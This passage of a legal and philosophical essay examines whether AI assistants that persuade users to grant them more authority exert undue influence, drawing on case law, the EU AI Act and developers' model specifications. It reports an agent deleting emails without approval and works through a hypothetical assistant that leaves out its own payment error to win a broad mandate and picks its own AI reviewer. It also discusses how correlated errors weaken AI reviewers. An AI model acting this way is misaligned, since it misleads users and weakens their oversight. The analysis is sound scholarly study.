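Suppose an assistant persuades a woman to pay £15 a month for a version that can act without asking her. The deployer is the recipient of the fees and can return them. If she also lets the assistant read her mail, the assistant uses that access, but the deployer may gain from the data. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that data collected by agents can inform targeted advertising or help a platform steer its users towards its partners.

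Now suppose she lets the assistant pay her electricity bill without asking her first. She has given up control, but the electricity company has gained nothing extra because she owed the money anyway. If she had signed a power of attorney for her nephew, he would be the recipient because he held the power, even if he made no money from it. The assistant has a similar power in practice, but the law does not recognise it as a person who can hold one.

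The deployer is the best candidate for the nephew's role, because it runs the assistant, decides what the assistant may do and can switch it off. It could fill that role even if it is not free to use the woman's permission for its own purposes. Trustees and attorneys are under the same restriction, and courts have never thought that it prevented them from abusing their position.

A court might not require a recipient in the ordinary sense. An English court held in *Naidoo v Naidu* that the doctrine can apply even if the trusted person sought no benefit. In *Daniel v Drew*, the aunt recovered her trusteeship even though her resignation had not transferred any of her own property to her nephew. Unlike the aunt, the user can usually take back control herself by changing a setting. She needs to identify a recipient mainly to recover fees, data or lost money, and to make somebody explain how she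 came to grant the authority. The deployer is likely to have the records of what the assistant told her.

It also matters how a court classifies the assistant. If the assistant is the deployer's instrument, the deployer is like the husband in Etridge and is responsible for the persuasion. If the assistant is an outsider, the deployer is more like the bank and can keep the monthly fee unless something should have alerted it to the risk. Ayres and Balkin's approach supports the first classification, because a company should not escape responsibility by using software to persuade people. A shop that only fills an order the assistant placed would normally be in the bank's position and could keep its payment.

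Most commercial assistants involve more than one company. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes control as split among developers, hosts and providers, which makes it less clear who is responsible. Suppose a savings bank offers an assistant based on another company's model, and the assistant persuades customers to let it move their savings without asking. If the bank earns more from the transfers, it is the recipient, even if the assistant's persuasive habits came from the developer's training. For the reasons Lord Eldon gave in Huguenin, the bank could not keep a pure gift by pleading its own innocence. The developer might still be liable for poor design. Ayres and Balkin, writing about defamation, would make each company's duty depend on its part in producing the system.

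Undue influence is hardest to apply to open-source agents. One example is OpenClaw, released in November 2025, which people can install themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a security researcher at Meta who told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails anyway. The agent exceeded its authority, so this was not undue influence. But if it had first persuaded her to let it delete emails freely, there might have been no deployer to sue, because she was running the agent herself. A company that supplied the underlying model might have earned fees from her use, but that is a weak reason to call it the recipient of her authority over her inbox.

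In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee argues that nobody should give an autonomous system authority to run a business if the law cannot subject it to duties and hold it accountable. This rule is easier to justify for a company, whose managers can harm investors and creditors, than for someone who wants help with their own email.

### Millions of users

The judges in Allcard examined one woman's life in a sisterhood, but a popular assistant may recommend the same setting to a million people, and a court cannot investigate how much each of them trusted it. Few of them would sue over a £15 subscription, and even disputes over estates rarely reach a verdict.

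Keren thinks the scale of digital manipulation is a reason to extend the doctrine, because the same techniques can now reach everyone. Dickinson (2025), in *Privately Policing Dark Patterns*, adds that judges can respond quickly to new designs, draw flexible boundaries and support regulators. A judgment about one user could lead a company to change what its assistant tells all its users, but someone with enough money and patience would have to bring the first case.

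The House of Lords gave a more practical answer in Etridge, where it turned a doctrine about private relationships into a routine that banks could follow for every non-commercial guarantee without investigating anyone's marriage. A court or regulator could similarly require a deployer to take fixed steps whenever its assistant recommends a broader permission. However, the Etridge protocol protects a bank that follows it even when a wife did sign under her husband's undue influence. A deployer might likewise come to treat its steps as a way to secure the grant of permission.

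Cheong and Zou prefer to adapt the law of unconscionable conduct, which focuses on the stronger party's behavior. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a court can find a company's "system of conduct" unconscionable without identifying a particular customer who suffered from it. This approach works well when a company gives millions of people the same one-sided recommendation. It would help the widow less if the recommendation was harmless to most users and improper in her case only because she had come to depend on the assistant.

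Statistics could help show whether undue influence changed decisions in a large group, but they can produce odd results. Under the California Civil Code, a cause such as undue influence counts only if the person would not have consented without it. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 users turn on automatic payments on their own, and 500 do so if the assistant recommends it. Assuming the recommendation put nobody off, it changed the decision of 300 of those 500 people, or 60%, so each of the 500 could argue that it probably changed her decision. If only 350 people had turned the payments on, the recommendation would have changed the decision of 150 of them, or 43%, and none of them could make that argument from the figures alone. A court that relied on these figures would be wrong about 200 people in the first case and 150 in the second. It could do better with the company's records, which would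 show what each user had read, and what the assistant had left out, before she agreed.

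## Rules on AI influence in law and in developers' documents

A court deals with undue influence after a person has granted authority, when an assistant may already have sent the payments. Legislators and AI developers have also written rules to try to prevent improper influence. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, including how a model should influence people and treat power.

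### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) covers anyone who places a prohibited system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so it can apply to both developers and deployers. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the conditions as cumulative, meaning that a system must meet all of them for the ban to apply.

The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these terms but do not bind courts. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, subliminal techniques can influence people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or how it affects them. An image hidden inside a picture is one example. Manipulative techniques undermine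 a person's autonomy, and deceptive ones give false or misleading information. An assistant that invents a deadline to get access to a bank account would be using a deceptive technique.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Without that change, the ban would not have covered most of the ways a chatbot can influence its users, because they can read every word of its argument.

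The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Parliament's amendments also added the word "effect", so a regulator need not prove that a company meant to change what people do. This removes much of the difficulty of applying the rule to systems that have no intentions, although the word "purposefully" still raises some of it. On this point, the guidelines state that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback even if its developer never wanted it to.

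Under *Article 5*, the distortion must work by "appreciably impairing" a person's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. California applies a similar test of causation to undue influence. *Article 5* takes much of its wording from the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. The equitable doctrine of undue influence is broader, because courts can apply it without evidence of pressure.

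Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Recital 29* of the Act mentions important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a regulator considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the victims are, among other things. An unwanted subscription at £15 a month would be unlikely to qualify, but the loss of someone's savings could.

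This condition is the clearest difference between the ban and the doctrine of undue influence. The aunt in *Daniel v Drew* recovered her trusteeship although she had lost little by giving it up. If a manipulative assistant gained control of a user's bills and then paid them all correctly, the user might have no significant harm to show under Article 5, but a court applying equity might well take her loss of control over the payments seriously.

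The EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative AI practices has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine does not determine whether the user's agreement remains valid, and this gap in contract remedies concerns Faraoni. The online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* gives the usual conditions for manipulation, though it also describes a ban on generated material depicting children that was not in the original Article 5. It warns that people who read only the label "manipulative AI" will think the Act bans most of the consumer internet.

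### An assistant that argues openly

Suppose an assistant tells its user that it would like to pay her bills without asking her first. It estimates that this would save her an hour a month, and discloses that it paid the wrong account in March and that its maker charges more for the service. All of this is true. Article 5(1)(a) almost certainly does not prohibit this, because the assistant has used no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects a person's autonomy. Similarly, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they do not treat an advertisement as manipulative merely because it is adapted to someone's preferences.

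The answer is less certain if the assistant leaves out the mistaken payment. Each sentence would still be true, but together they could mislead her, and that can count as deceptive. A regulator would have to decide whether she would have refused if she had known, and then whether significant harm was likely. The likelihood of significant harm would be hard to show from a single wrong payment that the bank returned within a week.

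The article applies least well when the assistant's influence comes from a long relationship. The recipients in Allcard and Hammond used nothing that would count as a technique under the guidelines. A user who has left her affairs to an assistant for two years may likewise agree to its proposal without much thought, even if the proposal is candid. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, but it does not list dependence on the assistant.

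The same conversation can therefore have different legal outcomes under the two sets of rules. If the analogy holds, a company in Ireland, where courts apply both EU law and equity, could comply with Article 5 and still lose the fees it earned from a dependent user.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Companies can set stricter standards for their models than the law requires. Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment, but it thinks firm rules are sometimes appropriate, including where their absence would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation".

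Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, Anthropic thinks something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict and customise it, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example through false urgency of the kind the superintendent used when he told Donald Odorizzi that he had no time to consult a lawyer.

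The constitution also covers the kind of dependence that Article 5 mostly misses. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find support elsewhere.

Anthropic gives the highest priority to what it calls broad safety, which largely means that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut down AI systems. Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways and should be willing to refuse power it ought not to have. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, quotes the aim of resisting "problematic concentrations of power". Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it considers giving them high-stakes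 power that people could not take back a much more serious step, and wants to avoid this for now where possible.

The ban on unauthorised power does not cover power that an AI persuades a user to give it. If Claude persuades a user to let it pay her bills, she has authorised it, so only the rules on manipulation can protect her.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced five underlying values, including human agency and honesty about what the model knows and does. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

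In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and quotes a passage about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI thinks such a model undermines human agency by substituting its judgment for the person's. GPT should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. For instance, it may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

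A new section requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make its actions easy to follow, and to report signs that oversight has failed. It also must not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was more specific about influence and power. It barred the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts, and from preserving itself or accumulating resources as ends in themselves. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice and reports no change to the "red line" principles, so these rules probably survive in some form.

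### Asking a model whether it should have more authority

If a user asks Claude or GPT whether to let it pay her bills without approval, both documents allow the model to say yes. Either model should give its honest view and reasons, mention its known mistakes, and accept a refusal without trying to wear her down. It should not use her affection for it as an argument. If she agrees, it should not make the permission harder to withdraw.

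The two approaches differ more when the grant of authority is large. Suppose a minister asks whether the model should permanently take over decisions on benefit claims. Under the constitution, Claude has its own reasons to hesitate, because Anthropic wants it to be wary of power, especially power that nobody can revoke. GPT would hesitate mainly because of its duties to preserve oversight and help the minister see what she may have overlooked. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning the human, then letting them make the mistake. That respects the minister's choice but leaves out the claimants, who would live with the result.

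A more ordinary problem is that deployers can instruct a model to favour their own interests. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the reorganisation, OpenAI promised never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise did not cover other businesses that build on the model, and the Spec let them explicitly steer its point of view within safety limits. The new version also lets developers ask for a particular perspective. A bank could perhaps tell its assistant to speak favourably of automatic transfers. Whether that was manipulative would depend on what the assistant left out.

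Neither company requires users to get outside advice before they give an AI more authority, although courts of equity give such advice great weight. Anthropic's guidance on emotional support comes closest to such a requirement. A modest extension would have Claude suggest that a user talk to somebody who does not work for her bank or for Anthropic before she hands over her savings.

### What a published intention is worth

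These documents describe intended behaviour. Anthropic warned in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". OpenAI gave several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training cannot cover every situation, and it may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in other situations.

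OpenAI tests its models with a set of short scenarios and reports broad improvement over time. Such tests can reveal a model that lies about a permission, but they are much less likely to reveal influence that builds up over a year of competent help, because each scenario starts afresh. Training can also encourage behavior that conflicts with the document, as Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model suggests.

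The wording of developers' documents leaves room for disagreement. The Lawfare essay complains that the constitution gives Claude competing considerations and in effect wishes it "good luck". Mowshowitz objects that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A request for more authority from a loyal, satisfied user is a hard case. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write such documents and listed eight open problems.

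If a company publicly promises that its assistant will not manipulate anyone, that promise could still matter in court. A user would have better grounds for saying that she trusted the assistant, and a judge could compare the company's records with the promise. This is an argument by analogy, and no court is known to have adopted it. It would also give companies a reason to promise less, since users would then have less to rely on.

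### The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the same companies argued in public about granting AI much more authority. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep control. Mills's sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

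Supporters of this view argue that if AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing it control is irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer drivers. Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

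Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Mills that people who work on AI safety extremely commonly expect a handover, but that only some of them welcome it. An employee who predicts a handover may therefore dread it.

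Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, reports that he argued AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said that efficient decisions do not justify giving up self-government. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", which is also how Altman had described a gradual handover.

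Axios stood by its report. The two accounts are compatible, because Amodei was describing his own view and the report also covered what some employees believe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Most of the February remark fits his distinction, because a life-critical decision can be a single task. His 2024 essay fits it less well, because in it he imagined AI systems distributing economic resources. But he presented this as one possible future and suggested that the distribution could derive from human values.

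Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The accusation has some merit, because OpenAI and Meta are also building systems that do more work without supervision. OpenAI has a new section on oversight in its Model Spec, but that section describes only what OpenAI wants from its models. Every participant also had a commercial interest, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market only a week earlier.

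The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to apply. A ministry that lets an AI system decide one benefit claim has automated a task. If the ministry lets the system decide every claim for ten years and dismisses the staff who could check its decisions, the system is governing claimants in practice, even though no official decided that it should.

The argument from results also leaves out how people come to agree. A victim of undue influence can undo even a fair bargain, so showing that an AI system would decide well does not show that the public accepted its authority freely. The comparison with cars is reassuring partly because regulators and insurers can count crashes independently. If officials instead depend on an AI system to gather and explain the evidence and recommend who should decide, a democratic vote would make the grant of authority formally legitimate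 but would not reveal how far the system had shaped the choice.

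## An assistant that recommends its own promotion: is the consent free?

The following example is invented. Moira owns a kitchen equipment shop. For 14 months, an AI assistant supplied by an accounting-software company has read her suppliers' invoices and prepared payments for her to approve. It has prepared 1,260 payments and made three mistakes. Her largest bill in that time was £18,400, for Christmas stock, and her business account usually holds about £70,000.

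Late one Friday in December, the assistant recommends that Moira let it pay any bill up to £50,000 without her approval. It tells her, truthfully, that approvals take her four hours a month and that more than 99% of its payments have been correct. It doesn't mention that she has never had a bill anywhere near £50,000. It also leaves out a duplicate payment of £6,200, which the supplier returned after five weeks of emails with the assistant, so Moira never heard about it. It drafts the mandate, an instruction telling her bank to accept its payments, and proposes that another copy of the same model check the mandate now and review large payments later. The copy finds nothing wrong. Moira signs, and the software company starts charging her an extra £40 a month.

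### The English test

By analogy, the software company is the recipient. Moira would first have to prove that she relied on the assistant. The company's records help her because they show that she stopped opening the invoices in the fourth month and now approves most payments within seconds. The company could answer that she relied on the assistant to read invoices, not to decide who should control her account. But she trusted its advice about the mandate because it knew her bills, so the two kinds of reliance are hard to separate.

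She would also have to show that the grant calls for explanation. A wish to save four hours a month explains why she would automate routine bills, but not why she would set a limit almost three times her largest bill and more than two-thirds of her usual balance. The company could reply that a mandate is not a gift. On this view, the assistant may pay only genuine bills, so she loses nothing by setting a high limit, and people often accept credit limits they never expect to reach. She may have seen it that way, but the limit also determines how much she could lose if the assistant misreads an invoice or a fraudster sends a forged one.

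The company would then need evidence that she decided freely. Her signature and the clearly worded mandate show that she understood what she was allowing. But she lacked facts that were in the assistant's records, much as Dennis Pritler gave away his savings without hearing figures that his neighbour knew. The company's only evidence that she was advised is the second copy's approval, which is worth little if the copy is not independent.

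Moira would have a reasonable but uncertain case. She would rarely need it, because she can cancel the mandate herself. The case would matter if the assistant paid a forged invoice for £31,000 and the company refused to compensate her because she had authorised such payments.

### The American signs of procurement

The seven signs that the Supreme Court of Florida collected in Carpenter concern wills, but most of them have a counterpart here.

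| Sign of procurement | Moira's mandate |
|---|---|
| Present at the signing | Yes: she signed in the assistant's chat window |
| Present when she said she wanted it | Yes: the assistant had just raised the idea |
| Recommended the lawyer | By analogy: it proposed the reviewer |
| Knew the contents beforehand | Yes: it drafted them |
| Instructed the lawyer | By analogy: it wrote the reviewer's instructions |
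| Found the witnesses | No: the bank required none |
| Kept the document | Yes: the company's system stores it |

Six of the seven signs are present, compared with at least four in Mary Carpenter's case. But the count overstates the evidence, because any assistant that drafts documents in a chat window will be "present" at the signing and know the contents, even if the idea was entirely the user's. If Moira had typed "can't you just pay these?", drafting the mandate would have been ordinary service.

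The assistant raised the idea and chose and instructed the reviewer, which is more significant. Under Carpenter, the company could dispel the presumption with a reasonable explanation, such as that software that recommends a setting normally prepares it too. That would explain the draft well, but it is a poor explanation for the choice of reviewer. Even if the presumption were dispelled, a judge could still weigh all of these facts. In California, Moira would also have to show the inequitable result that the statute requires, and a mandate that has so far paid only genuine bills may not have produced one.

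### Four changes to the facts

Suppose the limit is £200 instead of £50,000, and two-thirds of Moira's bills fall below it. Convenience would then explain the grant, so she would probably need direct evidence of improper persuasion. The missing facts would also matter less, because a repeat of the £6,200 mistake would need her approval. But the assistant could still empty a £70,000 account with 350 payments of £200, so a careful adviser would add a monthly cap.

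Suppose the limit is still £50,000, but Moira first consults her accountant, who charges by the hour and earns nothing from the software company. The accountant reads the bank statements, finds the duplicate payment and asks why she needs a limit above £20,000. If Moira still signs for £50,000, the company has strong evidence that the decision was hers, even if it was a poor one. If the accountant only confirms that the mandate is properly worded, the advice adds very little evidence.

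Moira can revoke the assistant's authority with one tap, which makes the grant smaller. This does not show that she gave it freely, and revoking it cannot bring back money already sent. She also needs a reason to revoke it, and if the assistant writes the monthly summary of her payments, it controls much of the information that might give her one. A 24-hour delay on bills above £5,000, with a notice sent directly by her bank, would make the power to revoke considerably more useful.

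A one-month trial would show Moira how automatic payments work in practice, but it would be weak evidence that they are safe. At the earlier rate of three mistakes in 1,260 payments, 90 payments have about an 81% chance of containing none, so a month without mistakes would be likely even if the assistant were no more reliable than before. If automatic payments continue after the trial unless she objects, the company learns little from her silence. If they stop unless she signs again, she has to make a second decision with more experience.

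### What her approval tells us

Call a grant good if Moira would still choose it after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Suppose an assistant recommends 200 grants to her, half of them good, and she approves 95 of the good ones and 85 of the bad ones. Then 95 of her 180 approvals, or about 53%, are for good grants. The chance was 50% before she answered, so her approval is almost no evidence that a grant is good.

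A more careful owner approves 90% of the good grants and 20% of the bad ones. Of her 110 approvals, 90 (about 82%) are for good grants. She turns down slightly more good proposals than Moira does, but her approval is much better evidence that a grant is good because she rejects most of the bad ones.

Moira's refusals are more informative than her approvals. She refuses five good grants and 15 bad ones, so a refusal lowers the chance that the grant is good from 50% to 25%. A company that responds to a refusal by asking again next week ignores her more informative answer.

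The starting odds matter too. If 80% of the assistant's recommendations are good, about 82% of the grants Moira approves will be good, the same figure as for the careful owner. But her approval has added less than two percentage points. The company could then reasonably say that the assistant deserves trust, though her signature would be only weak evidence of that.

The assumed rates are plausible. Anthropic reported approval rates of 97% for all requests from its programming agent and about 86% for planted dangerous ones. If shop owners approved good mandates at the first rate and bad ones at the second, an approval would again raise the chance that a mandate is good from 50% to about 53%. But a shop owner would probably think harder about a mandate than a programmer does about one more command.

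None of this shows that the influence was undue. Moira might approve 85% of bad grants because she is busy, and a busy person can consent freely. The calculation shows only that her approval by itself is weak evidence that a grant is good, which is a reason to look at how the assistant obtained it.

### Good reasons from an interested party

Approvals take Moira four hours a month whether she hears this from the assistant, her accountant or a stranger. A good reason is just as good whoever offers it, so she would reason badly if she rejected the mandate merely because the assistant proposed it. On this view, she consents freely if she understands good reasons and acts on them.

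Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that rational persuasion can be wrong, though other considerations may justify it. They describe rational persuasion as intentionally bringing someone to adopt an attitude only by giving her reasons for it, which she recognises and acts on. Philosophers often treat this as harmless because she can still make up her own mind. Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make influence wrong: it interferes with a person's autonomy, leads her into a mistake, treats her as less than an equal, harms her, or comes from someone who lacks the standing to offer it.

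In their example of a mistake, a woman knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly but wants a man to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so and that nobody he has spoken to mentioned a closure. Each statement is true and would ordinarily be evidence that the shop was open, but together they mislead him. Moira's assistant did something similar when it reported that more than 99% of its payments were correct and left out the £6,200. The percentage is a good reason to trust it with small bills but a much weaker reason to trust it with large ones, because one large mistake can cost more than hundreds of correct small payments save.

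It is harder to judge whether the assistant has standing to suggest its own promotion. Mitchell and Douglas think that a close friend may offer unsolicited advice on a personal decision where a near-stranger should not, partly because the friend is likely to know what the person values and to have her interests at heart. By that reasoning, fourteen months with Moira's accounts would give the assistant more standing. In equity, though, the same closeness makes a grant more suspicious. The two positions are compatible if the difference lies in who benefits. A friend who recommends a holiday gains nothing from it, but a bookkeeper who recommends that she be allowed to sign cheques stands to gain authority. She may still make the suggestion, but she should say what she stands to gain and leave time for someone else to comment.

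The timing of advice also matters. Mitchell and Douglas, developing an argument by the philosopher George Tsai, say that advice can come too early and crowd out a person's own thinking. She may then make a choice that does not fit her values, which they count as a harm even if she never notices. The assistant gave Moira a finished mandate before she had thought about any alternative. With a weekend to think, she might have decided to hire her niece for four hours a month instead.

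The argument from good reasons therefore supports part of the mandate. Moira has a good reason to automate routine bills, and it remains a good reason despite the assistant's interest. But it does not justify a £50,000 limit, and having a good reason does not show that she acted on it. She may instead have signed because the assistant is usually right and it was late on a Friday.

### Influence that the owner cannot see

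Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, usually through their weaknesses. In their example, you love martinis but should not drink. If one group of friends parades fine martinis in front of you and you give in, they have not manipulated you, because you knew what they were doing and could choose whether to resist. Another group knows that you worry about your weight and posts articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober without realising that they planned it, which makes it manipulation even though you agree that the decision was better.

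By this standard, Moira's assistant was mostly open, since it said what it wanted her to do and why. But suppose the company had found that shop owners accept broader permissions late on Fridays, after a long run of approvals, and timed the recommendation to match. Or suppose the assistant proposed £50,000 because the extra fee starts at that amount. If Moira learned of either, she would have reason to feel that someone else's plan had steered her decision, even if the advice was sound.

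Susser and colleagues require the hiding to be intentional, which is a problem if the assistant learned the Friday pattern from data and nobody at the company knew. Their concept of a manipulative practice, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, partly solves this problem. An investigator can examine such a strategy without proving what went on in one user's mind. If the company rewards its assistant for every broader permission it obtains and never checks how it obtains them, a reasonable person should expect some of the assistant's methods to be manipulative, so the company's ignorance is a poor defence.

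They also think a person can be manipulated even if she would have made the same choice anyway, because the wrong is interfering with how she decides. The test in the California Civil Code, by contrast, is whether she would otherwise have refused. If Moira had been planning for months to automate her payments, she may have a moral complaint about the Friday timing but no legal one in California.

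This account excuses too much open influence. Susser and colleagues report that other philosophers, including Anne Barnhill, count a blatant guilt trip as manipulation. Susser and colleagues disagree, because someone who knows she is the target of a guilt trip can weigh it as she would any other consideration. If she cannot resist, they call it coercion, and if she can, she has merely acted on a bad reason. On this view, an assistant that said "you look exhausted, let me take this over" every evening for a month would not be manipulating Moira. Equity can reach such cases, since the rule against outside advice in Allcard was not hidden. Hidden influence is a strong reason to doubt Moira's consent, but its absence does not show that her consent is free.

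### Power over many shops

Even if the assistant had told Moira everything, one could still object that its company could gain considerable power over a market through exchanges that are each nearly harmless. Suppose 200,000 shops give the company's assistant similar authority. When an owner asks where to buy saucepans, the assistant mentions one wholesaler first, which makes each shop two percentage points more likely to choose it. No owner would notice, and hardly any would have a serious complaint, but about 4,000 shops would change supplier and a rival wholesaler might close.

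On this argument, Moira's consent cannot make the company's power legitimate, because her giving or refusing the mandate would barely change that power. The wrong therefore lies outside her conversation with the assistant. Shop owners, suppliers and the public would have to decide together how much of this power to allow and who should supervise it.

The argument identifies a real problem, but not a defect in Moira's consent. If a court set her mandate aside, the company would still act for 199,999 other shops. Competition law or limits on what payment assistants may recommend would do more to address the problem, though they would also give some regulator a good deal of power.

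The number of shops that pay automatically affects Moira's freedom in one indirect way. If most shops do, suppliers may begin to offer their best prices only for payment within the hour. An owner who refuses the mandate would then lose money, and at some point she would no longer have a reasonable alternative to signing. Moira still has one because her suppliers give her 30 days to pay, but an owner who signs five years later might not.

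### When she is glad afterwards

Six months later, Moira says she is glad she signed. This seems to answer most of the worries about her consent, and Susser and colleagues' account of autonomy gives that view some support. On their account, people act autonomously if they could give reasons for their actions that they themselves endorse. Moira can do that easily, since she has her four hours back and nothing has gone wrong.

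But the assistant writes the monthly summary she relies on to know that nothing has gone wrong. She no longer sees the invoices, and she may have forgotten which suppliers tend to overcharge. She may also be repeating the assistant's reasons, as most of the specialists in the coin-toss experiment repeated their agent's arguments.

By the earlier calculation, her satisfaction may add little to the evidence from her approval. Suppose she would be glad about 95% of good grants and 85% of bad ones. If her later view were independent of her first approval, the two together would raise the probability that the grant was good from 50% to only about 56%. If she is glad for the same reasons that led her to sign, the probability stays at 53%, the same as with her approval alone.

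Some endorsements deserve weight even when the thing endorsed helped shape them. People who learned to read as children are glad of it partly because reading changed them, and nobody thinks that makes their gratitude worthless. If people could endorse only things that had never influenced them, they could endorse very little. The assistant's continuing influence on Moira is therefore a reason to test her view, but it isn't enough to dismiss it.

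A useful test would change the source of her information. Her bank could send her the full list of payments, and her accountant could tell her about the £6,200 and how the company chose the limit. She would also need a workable alternative, such as a month of paid help with approvals, so that her only choice was not between the mandate and a pile of invoices. If she still kept the mandate, her endorsement would deserve real weight.

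Someone would also have to ask Moira how she feels about the way she came to agree to the automatic payments, because she might be pleased with the results and still resent the process. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. Few people feel that way about paying invoices, and Moira can hand over that chore without giving up anything she values. She may care much more about deciding who controls her money.

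### When a second AI is an independent adviser

A human adviser is independent if she has no stake in the grant, knows the relevant facts and is free to advise against it. The second copy of Moira's assistant fails on each point. It belongs to the company that collects the fee, it read only the draft and the summary that the first copy gave it, and the first copy wrote its instructions. The company could fix all of this without changing the model by letting Moira's accountant write the instructions, giving the second copy Moira's bank records and charging the same whether she signs or not. Even then, a copy might not notice what the original had missed.

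A copy of the assistant in a fresh conversation would at least review the recommendation better than the original would if asked to reconsider. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as code changes and risky emails. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so a fresh copy should avoid much of the bias.

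There is also no strong evidence that a copy would favour the original out of something like loyalty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examines claims that models prefer their own answers and attributes, on average, 89.6% of the measured preference to models' uncertainty about hard questions, which leaves a much smaller real bias.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same errors if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. It also finds that more accurate models have more errors in common, so choosing a more accurate reviewer may make the review less independent.

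Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much correlated errors matter when several models judge which of two answers is better, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, they provide roughly as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right about 92% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

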